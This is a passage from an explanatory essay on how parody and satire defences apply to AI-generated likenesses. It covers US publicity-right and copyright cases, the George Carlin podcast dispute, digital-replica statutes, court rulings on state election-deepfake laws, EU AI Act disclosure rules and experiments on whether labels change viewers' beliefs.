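The same court reached the opposite result in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). Johnny and Edgar Winter were musicians, both with albinism and long white hair. A comic book featured two half-human, half-worm villains named Johnny and Edgar Autumn, with similar faces and hair. The brothers sued and lost, because a fan who wanted a picture of the Winters was unlikely to buy a picture of the villains instead. The justices added that it did not matter whether the comic was a parody, a satire or something else, as long as it was transformative.

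Two rulings on video games should worry anyone building a realistic model. Electronic Arts sold college football games whose players lacked names but otherwise matched real athletes. Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, found a Rutgers quarterback with his number, height, weight, home state and usual wristband. Sam Keller, who had played for Arizona State and Nebraska, brought a similar case. Two federal appeals courts ruled against the company in 2013, each by two votes to one. In both cases the majority stressed that the game showed a realistic athlete doing what had made him known, in the setting where he did it. Electronic Arts argued in *Hart* that users could change the players' appearance. The majority replied that any company could then excuse appropriating a person's likeness by adding a feature that let users edit it.

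The dissenting judges thought the majority should have considered the whole football game, including its stadiums, commentary, invented seasons and thousands of other players. This approach favours large productions over a ten-second clip, which may contain little except the person.

A fantasy setting doesn't always make a likeness transformative. The band No Doubt licensed its members' likenesses for the game *Band Hero*, then discovered that players could make the members' avatars sing other artists' songs. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court held that the avatars were not transformative even when they performed in outer space, because they were still exact copies of the musicians performing music.

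None of the games in these cases commented on the people in them, so the rulings do not amount to a ban on realism. The closest older precedent for a synthetic photograph, *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001), came out differently. In 1997 *Los Angeles Magazine* used a computer to put Dustin Hoffman's head, from a picture of him in character for *Tootsie*, on another man's body in a designer gown. A trial judge awarded Hoffman $3 million, but the appeals court reversed. It reasoned that the feature was not an advertisement, although it named the designers, so Hoffman had to prove actual malice. He could not show that the editors had meant readers to think the body was his.

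Drama about real people also has strong protection. FX's 2017 series *Feud* cast Catherine Zeta-Jones as Olivia de Havilland, who was still alive. De Havilland sued, complaining that FX had not asked her permission and that the script attributed words to her that she had not said, including a vulgar description of her sister. In *de Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), a California appeals court ended her case, holding that a person "does not own history" and has no veto over how writers portray it. If FX had instead generated de Havilland's own face and voice, it could still have argued that it was telling history, but it could not have pointed to Zeta-Jones's performance as what the studio had added.

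### Mocking the person whose face it is

A satirist can use a famous person's face to mock that person or to mock something else. Copyright law makes a similar distinction between parody and satire. The rap group 2 Live Crew recorded a crude version of Roy Orbison's love song "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the publisher refused permission. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use. Parody has to imitate its target to make its point. Satire that borrows a work to mock something else needs a separate reason for borrowing, since the satirist could have written new material.

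The justices thought listeners could hear 2 Live Crew commenting on the naivety of Orbison's song. According to Open Casebook's summary of the ruling, the group had not taken too many of the lyrics for that purpose, but the justices left a lower court to decide about the bass riff and the effect on the market. Alexi's *In what circumstances will a parody be considered a fair* quotes a passage saying that when a new work has no critical bearing on the original, its claim to fairness is weaker and factors such as commercial use matter more.

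The distinction can decide a case. A 1990s book retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the style of Dr. Seuss, and a federal appeals court found that it mocked the trial rather than Seuss. *Dr. Seuss, The Juice and Fair Use Revisited* traces the finding of infringement mainly to the Cat's striped hat, which appeared on both covers and 13 times inside.

The copyright rule gives some sensible answers when applied to faces. A realistic depiction of a prime minister admitting to bribery mocks the prime minister, so it needs the prime minister's face. A realistic depiction of a film star reading out the prime minister's budget may use the star only to attract attention. But the analogy fails in several places.

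A satirist who can't use a particular song can write another in a similar style, because copyright protects a work and not a general idea. But a satirist who wants to criticise a particular senator has to depict that senator. Famous people also stand for things beyond themselves. A clip of a billionaire boarding a rocket as the sea rises behind him might be about wealth in general, and it would be artificial to make the satirist prove that it targets this billionaire. Copyright and publicity rights also have different justifications, because copyright exists partly to encourage people to write songs, whereas a person's face exists without any legal incentive.

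The rule can also be too lenient. A realistic video mocking a neighbour's stammer has the right target by the standard of *Campbell*, but it is worse for targeting the neighbour. For likenesses, who the target is and what the work does to them matter more than whether the joke is about the person depicted. The California justices were probably right to set the distinction aside in *Winter*, though a pointless use of a bystander's face still deserves some suspicion.

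Copyright has become a less comfortable model for publicity rights. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Warhol's foundation over a magazine licence for one of his portraits of the musician Prince, which he had based on a photograph. The decision concerned the photographer's copyright and did not change California's publicity test. But the California court had used Warhol's work as its leading example of transformation, and the foundation lost a copyright case over what looks like the same kind of art.

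Europe's copyright test for parody is broader about targets. At a 2011 New Year reception in Ghent, the Flemish nationalist politician Johan Deckmyn handed out calendars whose cover imitated an old *Suske en Wiske* comic. In the original, a figure scatters coins to a crowd. Deckmyn's version turned him into the city's mayor and the people picking up the money into veiled women and people of colour. In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice held that a parody has two essential features:

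- it evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it; and
- it expresses humour or mockery.

A parody doesn't have to comment on the original, which means much of what American lawyers call satire qualifies. National judges must then strike a fair balance between free expression and the rights holder's interests. The comic's owners had a legitimate interest in not being associated with a discriminatory message.

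*Deckmyn* concerns parodies of copyrighted works and doesn't give anyone a right to use a person's face. Its first condition, that a parody must evoke the original while being noticeably different from it, is still useful for synthetic video. A clip that viewers can't distinguish from a recording of the prime minister evokes him but isn't noticeably different from something he might really have said, so it would fail that condition.

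### The George Carlin special

The best-known American dispute over an AI imitation of a comedian ended before a judge could rule on these questions. In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy*, hosted by the comedian Will Sasso and the writer Chad Kultgen, released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. The hosts presented Dudesy as an AI that helped run their show. At the start, its voice told listeners that they would hear an impersonation and not Carlin, who had died in 2008. It said it had studied his material as a human impressionist would. The special then presented new stand-up about mass shootings, social media and AI in a convincing copy of Carlin's voice, over computer-generated pictures.

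Carlin's daughter Kelly objected publicly, and his estate sued in a federal court in California later that month. The estate alleged that the makers had infringed copyright by feeding decades of Carlin's routines into an AI system, and that they had violated his right of publicity by using his name, voice and image to draw an audience.

A spokeswoman for Sasso later told reporters that Dudesy, the supposed AI, was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole special himself. If that was true, the copyright claim about training was much weaker. The publicity claim didn't depend on who wrote the jokes, because the audience had still come to hear a copy of Carlin.

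The parties settled in April 2024. The podcasters agreed to take the special down, never repost it, and not use Carlin's voice, image or likeness again without the estate's approval. The parties didn't disclose whether any money was paid. A settlement binds only the people who made it, so this one sets no precedent on parody.

The estate could argue that the disclaimer at the start addressed deception but not the use of Carlin's identity. It could also argue that the special aimed most of its jokes at American life, so under *Campbell* Carlin was more a means of delivering the jokes than their target. And the special showed a stand-up comedian doing stand-up, much as the video game in *Hart* showed a football player playing football. The podcasters could reply that the jokes were new, that impressionists have always worked this way, and that California's statute on dead celebrities exempted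 most entertainment works at the time. The estate's strongest argument is probably that an hour of new "Carlin" material competes with Carlin's own recordings in a way that a two-minute sketch about him wouldn't.

### Statutes on digital replicas

Legislators have since begun to write rules specifically for digital replicas, the term recent statutes use for realistic computer-made versions of a person's face or voice. Most of these rules apply to creative works as well as advertisements, so they need an exception for satire. The exceptions differ more than they first appear to.

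| Law | Status in December 2026 | Satire exception | Limit on the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | Applies only as far as the First Amendment protects the use |
| California's law on deceased personalities | Replica rules in force since January 2025 | Comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | None in the clause itself |
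| NO FAKES bill (US Congress) | Not law; blocked on the Senate floor in September | "Bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody | Must be consistent with the public interest; no sexually explicit replicas |
| Denmark's deepfake measure | Bill introduced in October; planned start at New Year | Works that are primarily caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society (2025 draft) | Misinformation that could seriously threaten others' rights or significant interests |
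| Indian personality-rights orders | Case by case, often interim | Genuine satire, parody and criticism | Tarnishing the person |

Tennessee's act protects everyone's name, image and voice, not just singers'. Its satire clause covers only what the Constitution would protect anyway, so a defendant relying on it may end up arguing about *Cardtoons* and *Comedy III*. California's 2024 amendment closed most of the gap that would have helped the *Dudesy* hosts. It requires consent for digital replicas of dead personalities in films, videos and sound recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. But its satire exception doesn't distinguish between mocking the dead person and using them to mock something else, so a court could still allow a new Carlin special.

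The NO FAKES bill would create a national right. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). U.S. Congress' *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to move it on the Senate floor, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

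The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in a substitute text by Blackburn and Senator Chris Coons, covers only "highly realistic" representations, so ordinary cartoons are excluded. Labelling a clip as AI-made or unauthorised is not a defence, though the label might help show that the work was bona fide satire. The text doesn't define "bona fide" or specify who judges the public interest.

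The bill's exception for documentary and biographical works does not apply if the replica creates the false impression of an authentic recording. Its exception for satire has no such condition, and the Tennessee and California statutes make the same distinction. Read literally, all three would exempt a satirical replica of a real politician confessing, even if it fooled people, and leave defamation law to deal with the deception.

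Denmark's draft law, translated into English in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), would ban making realistic digital imitations of a person available to the public without consent. It exempts satire, unless the satire is misinformation that could pose a specific and serious threat to other people's rights or significant interests. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* lists reputation, privacy, health and property among those interests. To decide whether an imitation is caricature, a court would consider how clearly it appears to be one, based on its graphic quality and the words, actions, objects and places shown. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act new ban on deepfakes* likewise stresses content and context.

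The prime minister's confession could therefore be exempt in Tennessee and unlawful to post in Denmark. The Danish clause seems better drafted for realistic video, because it lets satirists use a real face and withdraws protection only when the satire misleads viewers in a damaging way. But a lot of effective satire could count as a "serious threat" to a politician's reputation, so a court would have to enforce the separate requirement of "misinformation" to preserve the exception.

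Danish ministers have repeatedly postponed the measure. Mondaq's *DK proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics* (2025) gave a planned start of March 2026, and EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, gave July. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported a new bill in October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, who had found that someone had turned a picture of her into a video, hoped the law would take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). In December, Olson's *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (2026) described the law as a way for individuals to get deepfakes removed under the EU's Digital Services Act. The final wording of the exception may differ from the 2025 draft.

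Danish judges already have some experience with parody that targets something other than the thing it copies. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that had drawn the Little Mermaid statue as a zombie to illustrate an article about Danish public debate. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that Parliament followed the ruling by adding a parody exception to the Copyright Act in 2024.

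Indian courts have moved fastest, mostly through interim orders. In 2023 the Delhi High Court stopped a group of defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, voice, image and catchphrase, including with AI. The judge accepted that free speech covers genuine satire and parody, but not when it goes so far as to tarnish the person. Satirists will find that limit hard to work within, because they usually intend some tarnishing. Many such orders also bind unidentified people who have had no chance to defend their work. In the actor Jackie Shroff's 2024 case, the same court was more careful. It acted against several sellers and an AI chatbot, but declined to take down a YouTuber's comic "Thug Life" video of him without first hearing from its maker, partly out of concern for free expression.

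### What happens after a complaint

A person depicted in a clip can often get it removed long before a judge considers the satire clause. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes this a central objection to the American bill in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (2026), arguing that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress.

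The procedure supports his argument. Under the substitute text, a complainant sends the platform a signed notice stating a good-faith belief that the clip is unauthorised and that no exception applies. To keep its legal protection, the platform must remove the clip as soon as feasible and, if it mainly hosts users' uploads, block matching copies. A satirist who wants the clip restored must sign a counter-notice in front of a notary, swear to it under penalty of perjury and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. The platform may then restore the clip, but not for at least 14 days, by which time a joke about a current event will have lost much of its impact.

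The drafters did include a deterrent. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents these points owes at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the satire exception in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This might restrain a film studio's lawyers, but it seems less likely to help an anonymous satirist, who would have to reveal their name to use it.

Developers of general image models would face less direct risk. The bill would make a tool's supplier liable only if the tool is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Tennessee's law also considers a tool's primary purpose. A general model should avoid liability under these tests, but an app called "Sing as [star's name]" probably wouldn't. A company that also runs a public feed for its users' clips would have to handle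 takedown notices like any other platform.

### Rights after death

In the United States and Britain, defamation law does not protect the dead. If a film falsely portrays a dead senator as a thief, his children have no defamation claim. But in some US states, a company that puts his face on a mug without permission may owe them money.

The length of protection after death varies widely. California gives heirs 70 years, Indiana 100 and New York 40. Tennessee gives ten years and then continues the right for as long as someone keeps using it commercially, which benefits the estate of Elvis Presley. The Danish proposal would give 50 years, according to EPRS. German courts limit the commercial part of the right to ten years. In India, the Delhi High Court held in 2023 that the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's personality rights had ended with his death, and it refused to stop a film based on his life.

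These differences mostly follow from what lawmakers think the right is for. If a famous person's likeness is property, their heirs should inherit it. If the right protects a living person's privacy and dignity, there is much less reason for it to continue after their death. Local industries also matter, since Tennessee and California have many entertainers' estates that lawmakers have reason to favour.

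Many American cases about a dead person's publicity rights depend on where the person lived when they died. Marilyn Monroe's executors told the tax authorities that she had been a resident of New York, which saved the estate tax in California. Decades later, the company that owned her rights sought California's protection, but in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that it was bound by the executors' earlier claim. Because New York did not recognise publicity rights after death when Monroe died, her heirs had inherited none.

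The NO FAKES text would let heirs hold the right for ten years, renewable in five-year steps up to 70 if they show recent authorised use. Recordings still on sale count as use, so the heirs of most successful singers would get the full term. The clause also counts films and videos in which the person is identifiable. Read literally, this means a documentary on sale could renew the right in a dead politician's likeness, extending heirs' control over the people historians and satirists most need to depict. The satire exception would still apply, but satirists would first have to argue their case with the estate.

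Letting publicity rights last long after death also assumes that heirs represent the dead person's wishes. OpenAI made a similar assumption when it let estates ask it to block a likeness, after users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Heirs may know what their relative would have hated, but they may also want to protect a brand.

### One singer, three requests

Suppose a living country singer's biggest hit is about the simple life, but she now flies everywhere by private jet. A user asks for a realistic video of her on stage, singing the hit's tune in a clone of her voice, with new lyrics about sending the plane back for her hat.

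The music and the singer's likeness raise separate questions. *Campbell* helps with the music, since the new words mock the song's message as well as its performer, though the user still shouldn't take more of the tune than the joke needs. On the likeness, the singer's lawyers would cite *No Doubt*, because this is a precise copy of a singer singing. The user would answer that no avatar in *Band Hero* criticised the band, and that the singer would never license this song. The user has the better argument in most American courts. It would be weaker if the words mocked the finance minister, because any singer could then perform them, although the American satire clauses don't distinguish between these targets. If the user wanted her likeness to sing a sincere new ballad, the result would replace her work and there would be no parody to defend.

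Next the user asks for a mock advertisement in which she promotes Kerosene, a perfume "distilled from real jet fuel". Neither the perfume nor the company exists. The video takes the form of a commercial but sells nothing, much like the fake Campari advertisement in *Falwell*. If the product were something more sensible, such as an ordinary skincare line, viewers could easily believe that she had launched it, and the video would look like a false endorsement instead of a joke about one.

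Finally, a charter airline wants to use the perfume video with its own logo and a booking link at the end. The joke is the same, but the airline now needs the singer's permission. Samsung once ran an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown turning letters on a game-show set, an obvious reference to the presenter Vanna White. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected Samsung's parody defence because the humour served to sell video recorders, and a jury later awarded White $403,000. One judge who wanted the case reheard warned that such rulings would let celebrities own anything that reminded people of them. His warning has some force for a robot in a wig, but much less for a video that copies the singer's face exactly.

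Making money doesn't by itself turn the first two videos into advertisements like the third. Cardtoons sold its cards and 2 Live Crew sold its records. The user could run advertisements beside the music parody and, under the Tennessee and NO FAKES exceptions, could use a relevant clip of the singer to promote it. A developer won't always know which kind of video it is making, since the airline could ask for the perfume sketch first and add its logo later in other software. The developer has much less excuse for not knowing when the prompt contains a real company's name, a price and a booking address.

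## Laws on deceptive media, and what labels do

Defamation and publicity claims belong to the person in the picture. Many US states have also passed laws meant to protect voters from realistic fakes before an election, and several let satirists publish such fakes only with a prescribed label. Judges hearing challenges to these laws have therefore had to decide how a label affects satire.

### The Kamala Harris video

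On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", uploaded a fake campaign ad for Kamala Harris, then vice president and running for president. A synthetic copy of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban* quotes the voice as also saying she is the candidate because "Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate". Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY".

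Elon Musk shared the ad on X the same day without mentioning that it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". He signed two bills on election deepfakes on September 17, and Kohls sued that day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

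AB 2839 applied to people who distributed election fakes, and AB 2655 applied to the platforms that hosted them. Judge John Mendez ruled against both bills in August 2025, for unrelated reasons.

### AB 2839 and the label that filled the screen

AB 2839 prohibited knowingly distributing, with malice, "materially deceptive" election content that showed a candidate doing or saying something they hadn't, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Content was materially deceptive if someone had digitally created or altered it so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The ban began 120 days before an election. Other clauses covered fakes of election officials, elected officials and voting machines. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages.

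Satirists were exempt only if they labelled their work as manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, so it would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video.

In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the test American courts use for most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. California had cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

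He rejected the means because California could have punished only falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. It could also have paid for public education or relied on fact-checkers. The law was also one-sided, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

California's lawyers argued that the law didn't cover satire, since satire doesn't pass for an authentic record. But earlier in the case they had argued that a voter could have taken the Harris video as real, and at the final hearing they took no position on whether the law covered it. Mendez treated this inconsistency as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague. He also imagined a satirical fake in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might lose her some votes and win her others, so nobody could say in advance whether it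 was likely to harm her prospects.

Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". In his 2024 order he thought a narrower labelling rule might be lawful, and he left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio. By 2025 he was less open to labelling rules. When California offered to drop the font-size rule, he replied that the state would then be singling out jokes for labels while leaving serious deception unlabelled.

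Mendez's reasoning is weakest on timing. A candidate who sues for defamation may wait years for a verdict, but a fake confession released the weekend before a vote can sway voters within days. He pointed to crowd-sourced fact-checks such as X's Community Notes, but fact-checks did not repair politicians' reputations in the research covered by PsyPost. His underlying argument is that voters should decide what is true, rather than the state or any viewer willing to sue. That is a much weaker argument against a company setting rules for its own product.

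The order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert. It doesn't formally protect anyone else, though its reasoning would apply to any satirist.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 would have required social media platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). X and the video site Rumble challenged it, arguing that it violated free speech and conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

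Mendez decided the case solely on the ground that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Courthouse News reported that he found the whole statute preempted. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) leaves the First Amendment claims undecided and protects only X and Rumble. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where X defended its victory in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*.

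The AB 2655 judgment doesn't settle whether a state may make platforms take down realistic satire, and it doesn't obviously help model developers. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provides, and a video model makes the clip itself. A developer could argue that the user who wrote the prompt is the author, but it would be unwise to build a product that depends on that argument.

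### Hawaii's law and the case for counterspeech

Hawaii's Act 191 resembled AB 2839 but added criminal penalties. From February of each election year until the general election, it was an offence to distribute materially deceptive media recklessly, disregarding the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. Media was materially deceptive if it met four conditions:

- it was an "advertisement", which meant almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side;
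- it showed someone saying or doing something they had not said or done;
- it would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe this had happened; and
- someone had made it with AI or other digital technology.

A first offence was normally a petty misdemeanour, but intent to cause violence made it a felony. The ban did not apply if a disclaimer ran throughout the video in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who had altered existing footage also had to cite the original.

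The Babylon Bee sued along with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The state replied that satire by definition can't deceive a reasonable viewer. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on January 30. People had mistaken The Bee's stories for news, and O'Brien's images looked remarkably like Green. At that stage Park had to decide only whether the law arguably covered their work, not whether a jury would convict them.

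Park then applied strict scrutiny. She accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in fair elections, although nothing in the record showed that legislators had considered a real example of a deepfake damaging an election. The outcome depended on whether less restrictive measures could protect that interest.

The main alternative was counterspeech, answering false speech with true speech instead of banning it. Hawaii's expert testified that deepfakes are so realistic and spread so fast that corrections come too late. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation also convinces people and spreads quickly, and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce its reach. Park found counterspeech "viable" despite the conflicting evidence. Both experts thought teaching people about digital media would help. The state's expert objected mainly that such teaching would cost more than a ban, and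 Park answered that a government may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii also hadn't shown that its existing laws on defamation and election fraud were inadequate.

The burden of proof explains much of this result. Hawaii had to show that the alternatives would fail, and it couldn't. That doesn't show that a correction reaches most of the people who saw a fake, or that it changes their minds.

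Park also found the law too vague. A satirist had to guess how much risk a joke posed to a candidate, and officials' own political sympathies would influence how they judged that risk. She doubted that anyone would sue over a fake that had helped them. At the hearing, the state conceded that the law could apply to a private message seen by one person. Park barred state officials from enforcing the law.

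### The same video in Minnesota

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The statute defines a deepfake as something "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. The law has no exception for satire. A candidate convicted under it can lose their nomination or office. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video.

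In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), three judges on the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused on February 9 to block the law. They did not decide whether it was constitutional.

Kohls lost because he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the law threatened him. His parody label was the main reason. Colloton reasoned that by labelling the video, Kohls had told viewers not to take its statements as actual facts, so the video was not a deepfake under Minnesota's definition. Kohls said he also posted unlabelled videos but gave the trial court no evidence of any. He also could not show that the law had deterred people from sharing his work, since users had retweeted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

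Franson, who had voted for the law in 2023, did have standing. Her repost had no label, and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator had found the video realistic. She lost because she waited sixteen months before asking for an emergency order.

Kohls's lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case. They objected that the word "parody" appeared in the title and not in the video, and that under the statute only the video's realism matters (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). The objection is sound as far as viewers are concerned, because people who watched Musk's post never saw Kohls's title. Under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, the same video can be lawful when one person posts it with "parody" in the title and arguably criminal when another reposts it without that word.

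Mendez thought that AB 2839 covered Kohls's video because it could fool people, and that the label the law required was an unconstitutional burden. Colloton thought that the label Kohls had chosen himself put the video outside Minnesota's law. The Texas judges in *Isaacks* had treated a disclaimer as one signal among many, which seems closer to how people watch videos. A viewer may miss a label, or read it and still believe that the candidate holds the opinions in the clip.

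### Montana and New Mexico

Montana's 2025 law targets AI-generated ads meant to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. Campaigns can't run them in the 60 days before an election without a disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee run by former legislator Dan Bartel sent mailers that used AI images to attack state legislators' voting records. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), written by Bartel's lawyers, describes an image of one candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, used to criticize the candidate's support for a higher gas tax. The images showed other candidates holding pride flags and wearing pins with their preferred pronouns.

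Three candidates filed complaints. The day before the court hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator conceded that the mailers were protected satire, according to Bartel's lawyers. Judge Susan Watters went ahead anyway, and on September 16 she found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was broader than necessary, according to AI Challenge Watch's summary, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her preliminary order protects only Bartel and his committee.

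The two kinds of mailer differ in how easily they could mislead voters. Nobody would believe that a gas pump really dispensed banknotes, but a legislator could easily have worn a pronoun pin, so a voter might think an altered photograph of one was real. Bartel's lawyers say the flags and pins symbolised bills that the legislators had supported. That is a reasonable way to use symbols in a drawing, but in a realistic picture viewers can mistake them for evidence. A law based on the intent to injure a reputation treats both kinds of mailer the same way, whereas a developer's rule should distinguish between them by whether viewers could believe the image is real.

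The litigation has continued in New Mexico, where The Babylon Bee (2026) filed a motion on August 11, 2026, asking a federal court to block a state law, HB 182. The Bee had already posted a satirical travel advertisement for New Mexico containing AI-generated material, and it told the court that it would not add the disclaimer the law requires to that video or any other.

| Law | Latest ruling or filing | Ground | Who is protected |
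|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Struck down, August 2025 | First Amendment; vagueness | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert |
| California AB 2655 | Struck down, August 2025; California appealed | Section 230 | X and Rumble |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down, January 2026 | First Amendment; vagueness | Everyone, as regards the state officials sued |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | Left in force, February 2026 | Kohls lacked standing; Franson delayed | No one |
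| Montana SB 25 | Blocked for now, September 2026 | First Amendment | Bartel and his committee |
| New Mexico HB 182 | Motion to block it, August 2026 | First Amendment | No one yet |

### Europe's lighter label

The European Union also requires labels, but its rules are looser for satire. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they only have to disclose this in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A small caption or a line in the credits might be enough. The American statutes that required labels in the largest letters on the screen had no such allowance.

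Satire gets the lighter duty only if it is "evidently" satirical. A video of the prime minister singing while a bridge collapses behind him meets that test, but the straight-faced confession does not, so its maker would probably owe viewers the ordinary disclosure. This is sensible, because evident satire needs a label least.

The disclosure duty also has a large gap, because it applies to "deployers" and the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist can therefore skip the disclosure that a broadcaster's comedy show would have to make for the same clip.

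Article 50(2) separately requires developers to mark synthetic images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. This duty applies to jokes too. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks, but it did not propose delaying the disclosure duty for deepfakes. A voluntary code of practice is meant to supply the practical details. Its first draft, published in December 2025, proposed a common icon for labelled content.

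### Do labels change what people believe?

American judges and European legislators both assumed that a label corrects a viewer's belief. The experiments support this only in part.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report three experiments with between 175 and 275 participants each. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another wrong, and some were first warned that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but many participants still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty, including some who said they believed the warning.

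The effect could be smaller for satire, because those videos showed a serious confession by someone who was not a famous politician. It could also be larger if viewers already suspect the politician. Either way, the finding undermines the idea that a visible "parody" label would make the prime minister's confession harmless.

A label that identifies a joke seems to work better than a general warning, perhaps because readers find it less insulting than being told they fell for a lie. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen tested labels on false political posts. Some labels marked the post as disputed by fact-checkers or other users, and another identified the publisher as a self-described source of humour. In a first experiment with 218 people, only the humour label reduced belief and the intention to share, and it worked especially well on people inclined to believe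 the post. A second experiment with 610 people gave similar results.

The wording of a label matters too. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023), Epstein and colleagues asked roughly 5,000 people in five countries which kinds of content various labels described. People associated "AI generated" with how content was made, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with content that might mislead. California's compulsory text used the word "manipulated", so it may have made satirists look deceptive even while exempting them.

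A plain AI label doesn't tell a viewer whether the event happened. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested such labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or a human had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. For satire, "Parody: she never said this" would be more useful than "Made with AI".

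### Do labels spoil the joke?

Mendez was confident that a compulsory disclaimer would ruin a joke, and Park quoted him with approval. Neither judge cited an experiment on whether people laugh less at labelled satire. They didn't need that evidence to object to a label that covers the whole screen, but the case against a small label is harder to make without it.

Research on spoilers gives weak support to the idea that a label does no damage to a joke. Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) gave 819 people short stories, some with the ending revealed beforehand, and readers tended to enjoy the spoiled versions more, even when the story had an ironic twist. But later researchers have found the reverse, and a joke depends on surprise more than most stories do.

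How much a label harms satire probably depends on the kind of joke. Kohls put "PARODY" in his title, and people who click on a sketch from a comedy show already expect a joke. But some satire works by briefly fooling people, as *Esquire*'s fake report about Joseph Farah did, and a label at the start would ruin it. A video could disclose the joke at the end instead, but anyone who stopped watching early would miss the disclosure.

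### What people infer when there is no label

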